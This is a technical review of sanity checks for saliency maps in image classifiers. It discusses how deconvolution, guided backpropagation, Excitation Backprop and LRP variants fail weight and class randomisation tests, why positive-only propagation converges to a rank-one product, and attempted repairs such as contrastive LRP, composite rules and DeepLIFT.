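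The conference version claims broadly that guided backpropagation shows "no change regardless of model degradation". In a follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the cascade on VGG-16 and made a narrower claim, that methods of this kind are invariant to the weights of the higher layers. They presented this as corroborating the 2018 finding for guided backpropagation, although the narrower claim no longer implies invariance to the early filters.

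### Edges without training

To show that a convincing picture proves little, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector is not trained and has no access to the classifier, so it would fail every version of the test. Its output still closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. They also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked almost unchanged.

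*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* explains the resemblance between saliency maps and the output of an edge detector using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a logit that sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights through which that pixel reaches active units. Where the image is uniform, nearby units are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, some units switch off and the sums change.

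This can be seen in a single row of pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. The filter (2, −2, 1) multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by 2, the pixel itself by −2 and its right neighbour by 1. Where the brightness is uniform, the filter's response equals the brightness, which is positive, so the units are active and each pixel's gradient is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. At the first bright pixel the response is 2·1 − 2·5 + 5 = −3, so that unit is off, and the gradients of the three pixels it covers become −1, 3 and 0. Ignoring the two ends of the row, the map is flat except around the jump from 1 to 5. Other filter weights would give other numbers, but visible structure could still appear only where the pattern of active units changes.

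This explains edges in one layer, but Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar holds for many layers. Two of the reviewers doubted that the resemblance was damning. A one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector followed by pooling, so edges in its map may be correct, and deep networks process edges too. The parts of the map that differ from the edge picture may also come from the model, so the differences could matter more than the likeness. Nie and colleagues had found such a difference in the background, which guided backpropagation leaves out. The comparison is good evidence that looking at a map cannot establish whether it depends on the network, but it doesn't establish that guided backpropagation is only edge detection.

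### Random labels

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a data randomisation test, which changes what the network learns. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising the training images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly too, but for a handwritten 0 they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and would have looked plausible to someone who didn't know about the shuffled labels. The argument for this test is weaker than the argument for the parameter randomisation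 test. As a reviewer pointed out, the features that help a network memorise an image may be the same ones that help to classify it, in which case a faithful map might hardly change. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of tasks confounds the results of both tests.

### The methods that the test left out

Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution or Excitation Backprop. They never mention Excitation Backprop in their paper, and they mention deconvolution only as the method that guided backpropagation builds on and when summarising what Nie and colleagues had found.

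Deconvolution's similarity to guided backpropagation is not enough to extend the result to it, though it explains why people do. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), groups both methods with the gradient, which passes the test. In the small network, the random output weights (−4, 1, −1) that left the guided map for A unchanged would turn the deconvolution map from (0, 3) into (1, 1).

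The 2018 experiments are even less informative about Excitation Backprop. The most closely related method that Adebayo and colleagues tested was ε-LRP, one of the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which they ran on MNIST for an appendix. Unlike the z+-rule, ε-LRP passes on negative contributions as well as positive ones, and in a ReLU network without biases it gives the same map as the gradient times the input.

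## Deconvolution and Excitation Backprop put to the test, 2019 to 2020

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf ran the randomisation test on a much wider range of modified backward passes than Adebayo and colleagues had, and found that both deconvolution and Excitation Backprop failed. They released the first version of their paper, *When Explanations Lie*, in December 2019 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. Their main finding is that many of the methods they tested ignore the network's later layers.

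### Two tests on three networks

The tests used a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16 is a plain chain of layers ending in three dense ones, while ResNet-50 has skip connections, batch normalisation and only one dense layer. These differences could affect how a backward rule behaves, so a result that holds for both networks is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

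One test, the random-logit test, kept the trained weights unchanged and computed one map for the image's true class and another for a randomly chosen class. The other test was cascading randomisation, as in 2018.

The two tests overlap at the output layer. The chosen class affects the backward pass only by selecting a set of output weights, so explaining a different logit has the same effect as replacing the true class's weights with another class's trained weights. The first step of the cascade replaces them with random weights. A map that changes little in both cases depends very little on the weights that define the class.

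Sixt and colleagues compared maps by SSIM, averaged over 200 validation images. To check that 200 were enough, they computed bootstrap intervals by repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recording how much the average varied. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of images, but not how the methods would behave on a fourth network.

In the cascade, randomising the output layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map without changing its pattern, so they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher score. The small network from the earlier sections shows how this can happen. If A's output weights change from (−1, 2, 1) to (−4, 1, −1), unit 2 is still the only active unit with a positive weight to A, so the z+-rule still sends all the relevance through it. But LRP starts from the logit, which has fallen from 5 to −1, so its map changes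 from (3.33, 1.67) to (−0.67, −0.33).

The allowance seems fair, because a user can already read the sign of the logit from the network's output. It also makes the results for LRP easier to apply to Excitation Backprop, which starts from a probability of 1 and so cannot flip sign. In the example, its map stays at (0.67, 0.33). Even the contrastive map stays the same under this draw, because the dual unit of A still sends all its probability to unit 1.

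### What happened to the maps

On the random-logit test, one group of methods produced almost identical maps for the true class and the random class, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Two maps made from the same photograph and the same forward pass have a good deal in common whichever class each one explains, so even a method that responds to the class can have an SSIM of 0.8. The earlier calibration by Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with random noise, so it could not show how much similarity to expect from this shared input. Here the second group provides a baseline, and the gap between the groups is more informative than either number alone. The baseline is rough because SSIM also depends on how smooth or grainy a method's maps are.

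Sixt and colleagues illustrate the failure with one photograph and saliency maps for two classes, "King Charles spaniel" and "Persian cat". The maps, made on VGG-16 using LRP with alpha 1 and beta 0 (the z+-rule), look the same. Someone who saw only the spaniel map would probably accept it as a sensible explanation of why the network recognised a spaniel, and would have no way of knowing that the cat map looks just like it.

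Cascading randomisation split the methods into the same two groups. For the methods whose maps had not depended on the choice of logit, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the dense layers and some of the convolutional layers had been randomised. Maps from the other methods changed. The grouping was the same for ResNet-50 as for VGG-16.

The table gives the outcome for each method in the authors' own summary.

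| Method | How it carries the signal down | When later layers are random |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Backward ReLU, no forward mask | Map hardly changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Backward ReLU and forward mask | Map hardly changes |
| RectGrad | Gradient, but only where its product with the activation is large | Map hardly changes |
| Excitation Backprop, Deep Taylor Decomposition | z+-rule | Map hardly changes |
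| LRP with α and β | Positive and negative shares, weighted separately | Map hardly changes |
| PatternAttribution | Weights combined with signal directions learned from data | Map hardly changes |
| LRP-z | Equivalent to gradient times input | Map changes |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from the activations on a reference image | Map changes |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | True gradient, alone or averaged | Map changes |

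LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also fails, although it propagates negative contributions as well as positive ones. Samek and colleagues used the same setting in 2015 (writing β as −1), and LRP ranked first in their test, which destroyed the highlighted regions. They explained only the predicted class, so their test could not have revealed this failure.

The saliency map hardly changes when only the later layers are randomised. Sixt and colleagues write in their slides that the map "is determined by early layers", and those layers have also learned something.

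### Which of the two methods had its own test

Deconvolution appears to have been tested directly, since no other method on the list uses the same rule and no other method's curve could have stood in for it. The slides credit earlier work only with showing that guided backpropagation fails, but Nie and colleagues had already found that deconvolution reproduces a photograph of a cat in a VGG-16 with random weights. The cascade added a layer-by-layer measurement on trained networks over many images.

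Sixt and colleagues describe Excitation Backprop as "equivalent to LRP-α1β0" and group it with LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition under the z+-rule. Their conclusion about it therefore most likely comes from the LRP runs, not from a separate run of Zhang and colleagues' procedure.

This substitution is sound for maps computed all the way back to the pixels, because the two methods share a rule that makes their maps differ only in scale. But Zhang and colleagues stopped the backward pass at an intermediate layer and got their best pointing results with the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop.

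Stopping the backward pass early could help, since the signal then passes through fewer layers in which the classes can become alike. In the small network, the winning probabilities for A and B at the three hidden units are (0, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0.75, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0.95. One layer further down, at the pixels, the similarity is 0.99. Adding up the feature maps at each position, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the classes harder to tell apart. If one class draws on a feature for fur and another on a feature for whiskers at the same position, the sum gives both classes the same value there.

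The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues recommended for telling objects apart, is a larger departure because it subtracts a second map that depends on the same output weights. Sixt and colleagues discuss it separately. Their experiments therefore support a firm conclusion only about the z+-rule run down to the pixels. Applying that conclusion to plain Excitation Backprop at an intermediate layer is an extrapolation, and the curve for the plain rule is very weak evidence about the contrastive version.

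### An independent test at intermediate layers

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues at Oxford filled part of this gap in the same year. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared several saliency methods at different depths of VGG-16, using Facebook's library for the existing methods. For each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, they computed one map for the class to which the network gave the highest probability and another for the class to which it gave the lowest. For one photograph, these classes were "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and "black widow spider". They calculated the rank correlation between the two maps.

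They argued that the correlation should be close to zero, because the least likely class is not in the picture and its map should be uninformative. The correlation was close to 1 at every layer they tested for both plain Excitation Backprop and guided backpropagation. Contrastive Excitation Backprop came closest to 0 of all the methods.

A correlation of zero is a debatable target. Grad-CAM and two other methods that sum over feature maps had negative correlations. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned opposing relationships between the classes. If the corgi's face is strong evidence against a spider, a faithful map could well mark the face for both classes, with opposite signs. A correlation near 1 is much harder to defend, because the same regions then rank highest for both a corgi and a spider.

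The experiment changes the class but not the weights, so it is not a parameter randomisation test. Rebuffi and colleagues did run a cascading randomisation test, on a photograph of an Irish terrier, but the figure covers only their own method and the activation-times-gradient method, with and without a modification they propose. Still, choosing another class amounts to choosing another set of output weights, so the class experiment makes it unlikely that plain Excitation Backprop would pass a randomisation test if the backward pass were stopped early. Even at VGG-16's last convolutional layer, with only the dense layers and a pooling step above it, the map barely changes with the output weights from which the signal starts.

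The low correlation for the contrastive version suggests that some difference between the classes reaches the intermediate layers. This difference is small compared with what the classes share, and it becomes visible once the subtraction removes the shared part. This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the zebra and the elephant. The low correlation doesn't establish that the contrastive maps are correct, since two maps can be uncorrelated and both wrong.

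Rebuffi and colleagues also repeated the Pointing Game. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the difficult images of PASCAL VOC07, using the best single layer for each method.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 53.0 | 67.9 |
| Excitation Backprop | 57.8 | 71.5 |
| Gradient | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 67.0 | 82.2 |
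| Grad-CAM | 74.0 | 82.3 |

The contrast again raised accuracy, by about 9 points on VGG-16 and 11 on ResNet-50. The plain version was much less accurate than the gradient on VGG-16 and about as accurate on ResNet-50.

Zhang and colleagues had left open how much of plain Excitation Backprop's accuracy depends on the class chosen, and the two experiments together bear on this question. On VGG-16, the method scores 15 points higher in the Pointing Game than always choosing the centre of the image, yet its maps for the most and least likely classes rank the pixels in almost the same order. Most of those 15 points may come from the network responding strongly to objects of any kind. The comparison is rough, because the Pointing Game used a network retrained on VOC07 and counts only the highest point of each map, which can move even when the overall ranking stays nearly the same.

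### Other randomisation experiments

Few independent weight-randomisation tests of either method seem to exist. The closest earlier result for Excitation Backprop is in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which includes a cascading randomisation test of LRP on VGG-16. The structure of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, and a modified version of LRP removed much of it. This agrees with what Sixt and colleagues found, but LRP is a family of rules, so the result applies to Excitation Backprop only if the experiment used the z+-rule.

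Later studies that used the test have mostly run it on guided backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld designed their own tasks and found that guided backpropagation did as well as the gradient. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied the test to object detectors, which are networks that name objects and draw boxes around them. They compared guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on three detectors and 15 photographs.

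In weight-randomisation tests on object detectors, the outcome depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. Each map was scored by eye for how much it changed when all the weights were random, with higher scores for more change. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 on the same detectors.

Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the 7 to the architecture. EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the ordinary gradient. The same should be true of deconvolution, which also differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. A good score on such a network would not be evidence about the backward ReLU, and the failures that Sixt and colleagues measured would not necessarily occur in networks with other activation functions.

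The low score on Faster R-CNN came from a checkerboard pattern that developed in its maps as the weights became random. The pattern raised their SSIM with the original maps, even though the grid had shifted across the image. The detector is labelled a failure in the captions, but the conclusion in the text is that all the methods pass. Both readings are possible because the test used 15 photographs and had no agreed pass mark.

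## Why positive-only propagation loses the output layer, and attempts to repair it

Excitation Backprop passes its signal from the output back toward the input by multiplying it by one non-negative matrix per layer. Sixt and colleagues argue that a long product of such matrices sends every starting vector in nearly the same direction. The chosen class and the output weights affect only the starting vector, so with enough layers they can hardly change the saliency map.

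### A stack of identical layers

With the signal written as a column vector, the map for class k is

Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ vₖ

where vₖ selects the class and each Z contains one layer's conditional winning probabilities. Each column of Z lists the shares that one upper unit gives to the units beneath it. These shares add up to 1, unless the unit has no active input with a positive weight.

Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, with columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Unit 1 passes 80% of its signal to the first unit below and 20% to the second, while unit 2 passes on 30% and 70%. The table shows how the signal changes for two classes, one starting at unit 1 and the other at unit 2.

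| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.563, 0.438) | 0.993 |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) | 0.99997 |

After eight layers, the maps for both classes have about 60% at the first position and 40% at the second. Adding a random output layer would make no visible difference. Whatever shares it gave to the two units, the resulting map would be a weighted average of the two maps in the last row, so the first position would still get between 59.8% and 60.2%.

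The bottom layer has much more influence. Replacing its columns with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8) would change both maps to about (0.14, 0.86). In the experiments, too, the maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the early layers.

### The theorem

A matrix has rank one if all its columns are multiples of a single column c. It can then be written as cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives c scaled by the number γᵀv. Rescaling the result for display removes the magnitude of that number, so v can only reverse the picture's sign. With the z+-rule, v comes from the later layers and c from the early ones.

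Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices A₁, A₂, A₃, … that converges to a limit and whose sizes stay bounded. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns, the product A₁A₂A₃… converges to a rank-one matrix. A₁ represents the layer nearest the pixels, and each later matrix represents the next layer toward the output.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of A₁ have no negative entries and span a cone. Each column of A₁A₂ is a sum of A₁'s columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside that cone. The columns of A₁A₂A₃ lie inside the cone spanned by those of A₁A₂, and so on. Under the theorem's conditions, these cones narrow to a single direction.

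To make this precise, Sixt and colleagues track sₙ, the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product of the first n matrices. Let vᵢ be these columns, scaled to length 1, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the non-negative weights that combine them into two columns of the next product. By the triangle inequality, the cosine between the new columns is at least

Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) / (Σᵢ aᵢ · Σⱼ bⱼ)

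This is a weighted average of the old cosines, so it can't be smaller than sₙ. The sequence therefore never decreases, and since no cosine exceeds 1, it must converge. If its limit were below 1, infinitely many later multiplications would each raise it by at least some fixed factor, and it would eventually exceed 1. According to the proof, only the excluded limit matrices avoid this contradiction.

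The theorem is slightly too general as stated. Repeatedly multiplying the matrix with columns (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0, 0.25, 0.25) by itself meets all the conditions, but the cosine between the first two columns of the product never rises above 0.67. The proof fails because it scales the columns vᵢ to length 1 and then treats aᵢ and bᵢ as entries of the next matrix. Those entries should also include the columns' original lengths, some of which can become negligible compared with the others.

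Excitation Backprop avoids this problem because its columns add up to 1. A simpler argument, standard in the theory of Markov chains, applies to such matrices and also works for a finite number of layers. The overlap between two units' shares is the sum, over all rows, of the smaller entry in their two columns. If every pair of columns in a layer has an overlap of at least m, that layer shrinks the total difference between two classes' signals to at most 1 − m times its previous size. In the two-unit stack, the overlap is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the difference halves at every layer.

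### From an infinite product to a real network

A limit theorem alone does not establish whether VGG-16's 16 layers are enough for the columns to align. Sixt and colleagues tested this with a simulation in their appendix. They multiplied random matrices with the same dimensions as VGG-16's layers, starting from the output, and tracked the median cosine between the columns of the product. For non-negative matrices, the median cosine's distance from 1 shrank exponentially, even when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within floating-point precision.

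They also allowed some negative entries, multiplying the positive part of each random matrix by α and the negative part by β. The products still converged for β below 4. This result goes beyond the theorem and helps to explain why LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 failed the randomisation test even though it propagates negative contributions.

The entries in these simulated matrices are independent random numbers, but a trained network's weights have structure that might keep some classes distinct. The simulation also treats each convolution as if its filters covered a single position, so it doesn't show what happens across the image.

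Convolutions are a problem for the theorem itself, because two units far apart in the grid take input from different places. Their columns have no nonzero row in common, so they are perpendicular, a case the theorem excludes. With 1 × 1 filters, this is true of any two positions, however many layers there are. The mixture of features at each position then converges, but the total at each position can still depend on the class. For example, if the two-unit stack were applied at each of two positions in an image, a class could still put 90% of its signal on the left and 10% on the right. After eight layers, both sides would divide their share between the two units in the same ratio of 60 to 40.

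Larger filters overlap, so the signal also spreads between positions. On a 7 × 7 grid, like the one in ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, units at opposite edges share inputs after three layers of 3 × 3 filters. Sixt and colleagues report considerable convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50. They also state that dense layers, which mix all positions at once, meet the theorem's conditions. In VGG-16, the signal passes through three dense layers before it reaches any convolution.

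To measure convergence in trained networks, they introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). They replaced the signal at a late layer with a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and propagated it back toward the input using the method's usual rule. They repeated this with another random vector and computed the cosine between the two signals at each layer. If the layers in between act like a rank-one matrix, the two signals end up along the same line, and the cosine is 1, or −1 if they point in opposite directions. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 paths per method.

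On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified backward pass tested. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP-z, which amounts to gradient times input, and LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+-rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, which largely answers the concern about finite depth. The test is also demanding because its random vectors contain negative numbers and can point in opposite directions, whereas the signals for real classes under the z+-rule are never more than 90 degrees apart.

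But CSC mainly measures local convergence. At convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the cosine separately at each position and reported the median. A cosine ignores length, so two signals can score 1 at every position and still differ in how much relevance each position gets. The random-logit test provides the evidence that whole maps become alike. Sixt and colleagues report that the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", each scaled to run from 0 to 1, differ by 0.000371 in L1 norm.

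### Why the theorem does not cover deconvolution

Excitation Backprop multiplies the signal by the same matrices whichever class it explains. Deconvolution has no such fixed matrices, because the signal determines which entries the backward ReLU sets to zero. This non-linearity meant that Zhang and colleagues needed two backward passes to apply their contrast to the improved version of deconvolution they label "Deconv", and they had to normalise the maps before subtracting them. Deconvolution also keeps the negative weights and removes only the negative values that result.

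Deconvolution can separate classes that Excitation Backprop merges. Suppose each layer has three units, with weights (2, −2, 1), (−2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, −1) on the three units beneath. If the bottom activations are all 1, every unit in the stack has an activation of 1. After eight such layers, the maps for units 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.996 under Excitation Backprop but only 0.08 under deconvolution. The weights of −2, which Excitation Backprop discards, keep the two deconvolution signals separate.

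In a wide network with random weights centred on zero, the backward ReLU aligns signals because it leaves them non-negative, but it does so slowly. Two perpendicular signals have an expected cosine of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.83 after eight. In the simulation, signals passed through non-negative matrices had aligned completely by the eighth layer.

Sixt and colleagues treat deconvolution's backward ReLU as a different kind of failure and refer to the image-recovery theory of Nie and colleagues. In that theory, a single convolutional layer is enough to recover the image, whereas Excitation Backprop loses class information through averaging over many layers. A repair that stops this averaging might not prevent deconvolution from recovering the image at the last step of the backward pass.

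### Subtracting a second map

Contrastive Excitation Backprop subtracts the map of a "not this class" unit from the class's own map. In the two-unit stack, if the class starts at unit 1 and its opposite at unit 2, their difference is (1, −1). This difference halves at every layer and reaches the bottom as (0.0039, −0.0039). The two original maps looked the same, but setting the negative value to zero and rescaling the difference for display leaves a clear mark on the first position.

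Sixt and colleagues accept that the subtraction increases class sensitivity, and note that it introduces negative entries into the top layer's matrix. But all the matrices below remain non-negative. They expect the maps to become insensitive to the class again with more dense layers.

This theoretical prediction needs some qualification. The difference between the two signals normally sums to zero at every layer, so it can't align with the common direction c, which has no negative entries. But the differences for all classes can align with one other direction. Only two maps would then be possible, one from the positive part and one from the negative part. In a deep enough network, the difference would also be too small to distinguish from rounding error.

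The networks Zhang and colleagues tested don't seem to have reached that point. The contrast raised accuracy on the difficult images about equally in VGG-16, where the difference passes through two more dense layers, and in GoogLeNet, where it passes through none.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) applied the same idea to LRP maps that extend to the pixels. Gu, Yang and Tresp first used the z+-rule (with a special rule for the first layer) to compute maps for each photograph's three most likely classes, plus a fourth map for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the four maps were almost identical.

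Gu and colleagues attributed this to information stored during the forward pass. The ReLU masks and pooling switches determine which units can receive any relevance, and these units are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, but they describe it as blaming "missing" masks and switches, whereas Gu and colleagues blame the ones that are present.

Even when stated correctly, the explanation based on masks and switches is incomplete. LRP-z relies on the same masks and switches, yet Sixt and colleagues found that its maps change with the class. In the two-unit stack, the maps converge even though both units receive relevance and there is no pooling. Masks and switches limit where relevance can go but don't determine how much goes to each place. Gu and colleagues noted that these amounts may differ slightly between classes, and the theorem explains why the differences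 are so small.

Contrastive LRP, a proposed remedy, subtracts a second map from the target class's map. One version makes the second map by spreading the target's score evenly over all the other classes and propagating it back. The other negates the target class's output weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. LRP conserves the total score, so the two maps have the same sum and need no normalisation before subtraction. In photographs of zebras and elephants, plain LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the animal that matched the class.

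Gu and colleagues then tested whether the highest point of each map mattered to the network. In each ImageNet validation image, they replaced a 9 × 9 patch at that point with the average of the same pixels across the dataset. The table shows how much the activation of the correct class fell on average.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.38 |
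| Guided backpropagation | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| LRP | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The contrast helped on AlexNet but made little difference on VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation barely depends on the output weights, so a high score here is poor evidence of class sensitivity. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and covering a prominent part of it usually lowers the score of the correct class.

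A smaller experiment by Gu and colleagues is more persuasive. They mapped eight units from VGG-16's first dense layer on a picture of a toyshop. LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, while contrastive LRP highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the patch highlighted for one unit often reduced that unit's activation more than the others', so the contrastive maps contained information about individual units, at least for this image. They also found that many active units shared the same map. That would fit with only a few directions remaining after the backward pass, though the units may simply respond to the same toys.

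According to Sixt and colleagues, contrastive LRP essentially displays the tiny difference they measured between the cat and spaniel maps, and the convergence remains. They are right, but a small difference can still be informative if it is well above rounding error. A more serious limitation is that a user who sees a bold highlight on the zebra can't tell that the same calculation made the two classes' maps almost equal before the subtraction.

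Proponents have continued to recommend the approach. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) repeats the claim that contrastive LRP, which it describes as "our work", gives better explanations than LRP in visual and quantitative comparisons. The *EVO-LRP* method (2025) also subtracts an all-class map to remove what the classes share.

### Different rules for different layers

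The positive-only rule became popular partly because it gives stable, readable maps in deep networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) still lists using the positive-only rule in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images, and notes that the rule has no free parameter.

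Composite LRP is meant to keep this stability without losing class information. It uses LRP-z, or the nearly identical ε-LRP, for the dense layers near the output and the α-β rule for the convolutional layers below. At the input it often adds a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly. Several research groups had adopted this combination because the maps looked better. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to measure its effect.

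Their measure divides the share of positive relevance inside the box around the named object by the share of the image that the box covers, so relevance spread evenly over the image scores 1. They also checked that the networks mostly relied on the objects. Covering the object lowered the class's logit more than covering the rest of the image did, especially for small objects. This partly answers the objection that a faithful map might highlight the background.

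| Method | VOC07, CaffeNet | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 in all layers | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| LRP-z in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.94 | 1.64 |
| Composite, α = 1 and β = 0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite, α = 2, with the flat rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |

The gain was large on VOC07, where one photograph often contains several classes. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that the α-β rule tends to mark every object in the picture, which does little harm on ImageNet because each image has only one labelled class. Without the correction for box size, the composite with α = 1 put 69.0% of its relevance inside the box on ImageNet, slightly less than the uniform rule's 69.9%. They also observed that using the α-β rule in the upper layers loses the object's location, as one would expect from the theorem for α = 1.

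When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, composite LRP's maps changed, so the method no longer ignores the output layer. But the underlying structure of the image stayed in place, and only its local brightness seemed to change. The CSC measurements explain this by showing that the signals for different starting vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers but began to converge as soon as the α-β rule was applied.

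The result is roughly a coarse map that depends on the class, filled in with fine detail that is the same for every class. The coarse part may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the network relied on the dog or the cat, but the detail is not evidence of which features mattered most. For example, sharp whiskers in the map for "tiger cat" do not establish that the whiskers counted for more than the fur next to them.

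Composite LRP works less well on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. Below it, an averaging layer treats all positions alike, and the 3 × 3 filters then mix the signal across the small 7 × 7 grid. Sixt and colleagues conclude that composite LRP does not solve the global convergence in this network. Changing the rule in the dense layers can help only if enough spatial information passes through them.

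The combination was still in use in 2024, when *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* applied it to object detectors, with ε-LRP in the deep layers and α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional ones. The paper describes this as following general principles for classifiers, since detectors have no established best practice.

### Letting negative relevance through

Another approach keeps the negative contributions in every layer. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 gives them enough weight to reduce the convergence on VGG-16, but its maps are noisier, and it still converges considerably on ResNet-50.

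DeepLIFT was the only modified backward pass that passed all the tests by Sixt and colleagues. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) designed it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to explain how an output differs from its value on a reference input, such as a blank image. It assigns each input a contribution, and the contributions add up to that difference. They had already criticised deconvolution and guided backpropagation for discarding negative signals, which can hide inputs that count against a class.

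In DeepLIFT, an input's contribution to a unit in a dense or convolutional layer is the weight times the input's change from the reference. At a ReLU, Rescale, one of DeepLIFT's two rules, multiplies the signal by the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. This ratio can be nonzero where the gradient is zero, so DeepLIFT can still credit a feature whose effect has saturated.

The small network with pixels (2, 1) shows what negative relevance adds. With a blank reference, unit 1 contributes −1 to the logit of A and unit 2 contributes 6. The second pixel has a weight of −1 into unit 1, so it reduces that unit's negative effect on A. DeepLIFT gives the pixel 1 for this and 2 for its effect through unit 2, a total of 3. The first pixel gets 4 through unit 2 and −2 through unit 1, a total of 2. The map is therefore (2, 3), which adds up to the logit of 5. Excitation Backprop drops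 the negative weight from unit 1 to A, so it propagates no relevance through unit 1.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but at each layer a negative signal that passes through a negative weight adds to the positive relevance below. Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing of signs kept DeepLIFT from converging by building a version in which positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries, so the theory predicts that both chains converge.

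The modified version did converge, and was among the fastest of all the methods to do so, although on ResNet-50 numerical instability brought its cosine down to 0 in the first layers. Its convergence is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because a single change to a method that had passed produced the predicted failure. Comparing Excitation Backprop with the gradient is less convincing because they differ in several ways.

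Passing the test doesn't make DeepLIFT's maps correct. They depend on the reference, and Shrikumar and colleagues say that choosing a good one takes knowledge of the subject and that using several may be best. DeepLIFT also reduces to the gradient times the input, as in the small network, when the reference is blank, the Rescale rule is used and the ReLU network has no biases. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps still looked like the photograph after randomisation.

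## What the failure proves: the dispute since 2020

Critics of the randomisation test mostly accept that a map meant to explain a network should depend on that network, but they dispute how much a failed test proves. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a map does not depend on the weights of the later layers, that it does not depend on the class it explains, and that it is useless. The experiments of 2020 support the first two, both for deconvolution and for the z+-rule applied down to the pixels. Whether such a map is useless depends on what someone wants to learn from it.

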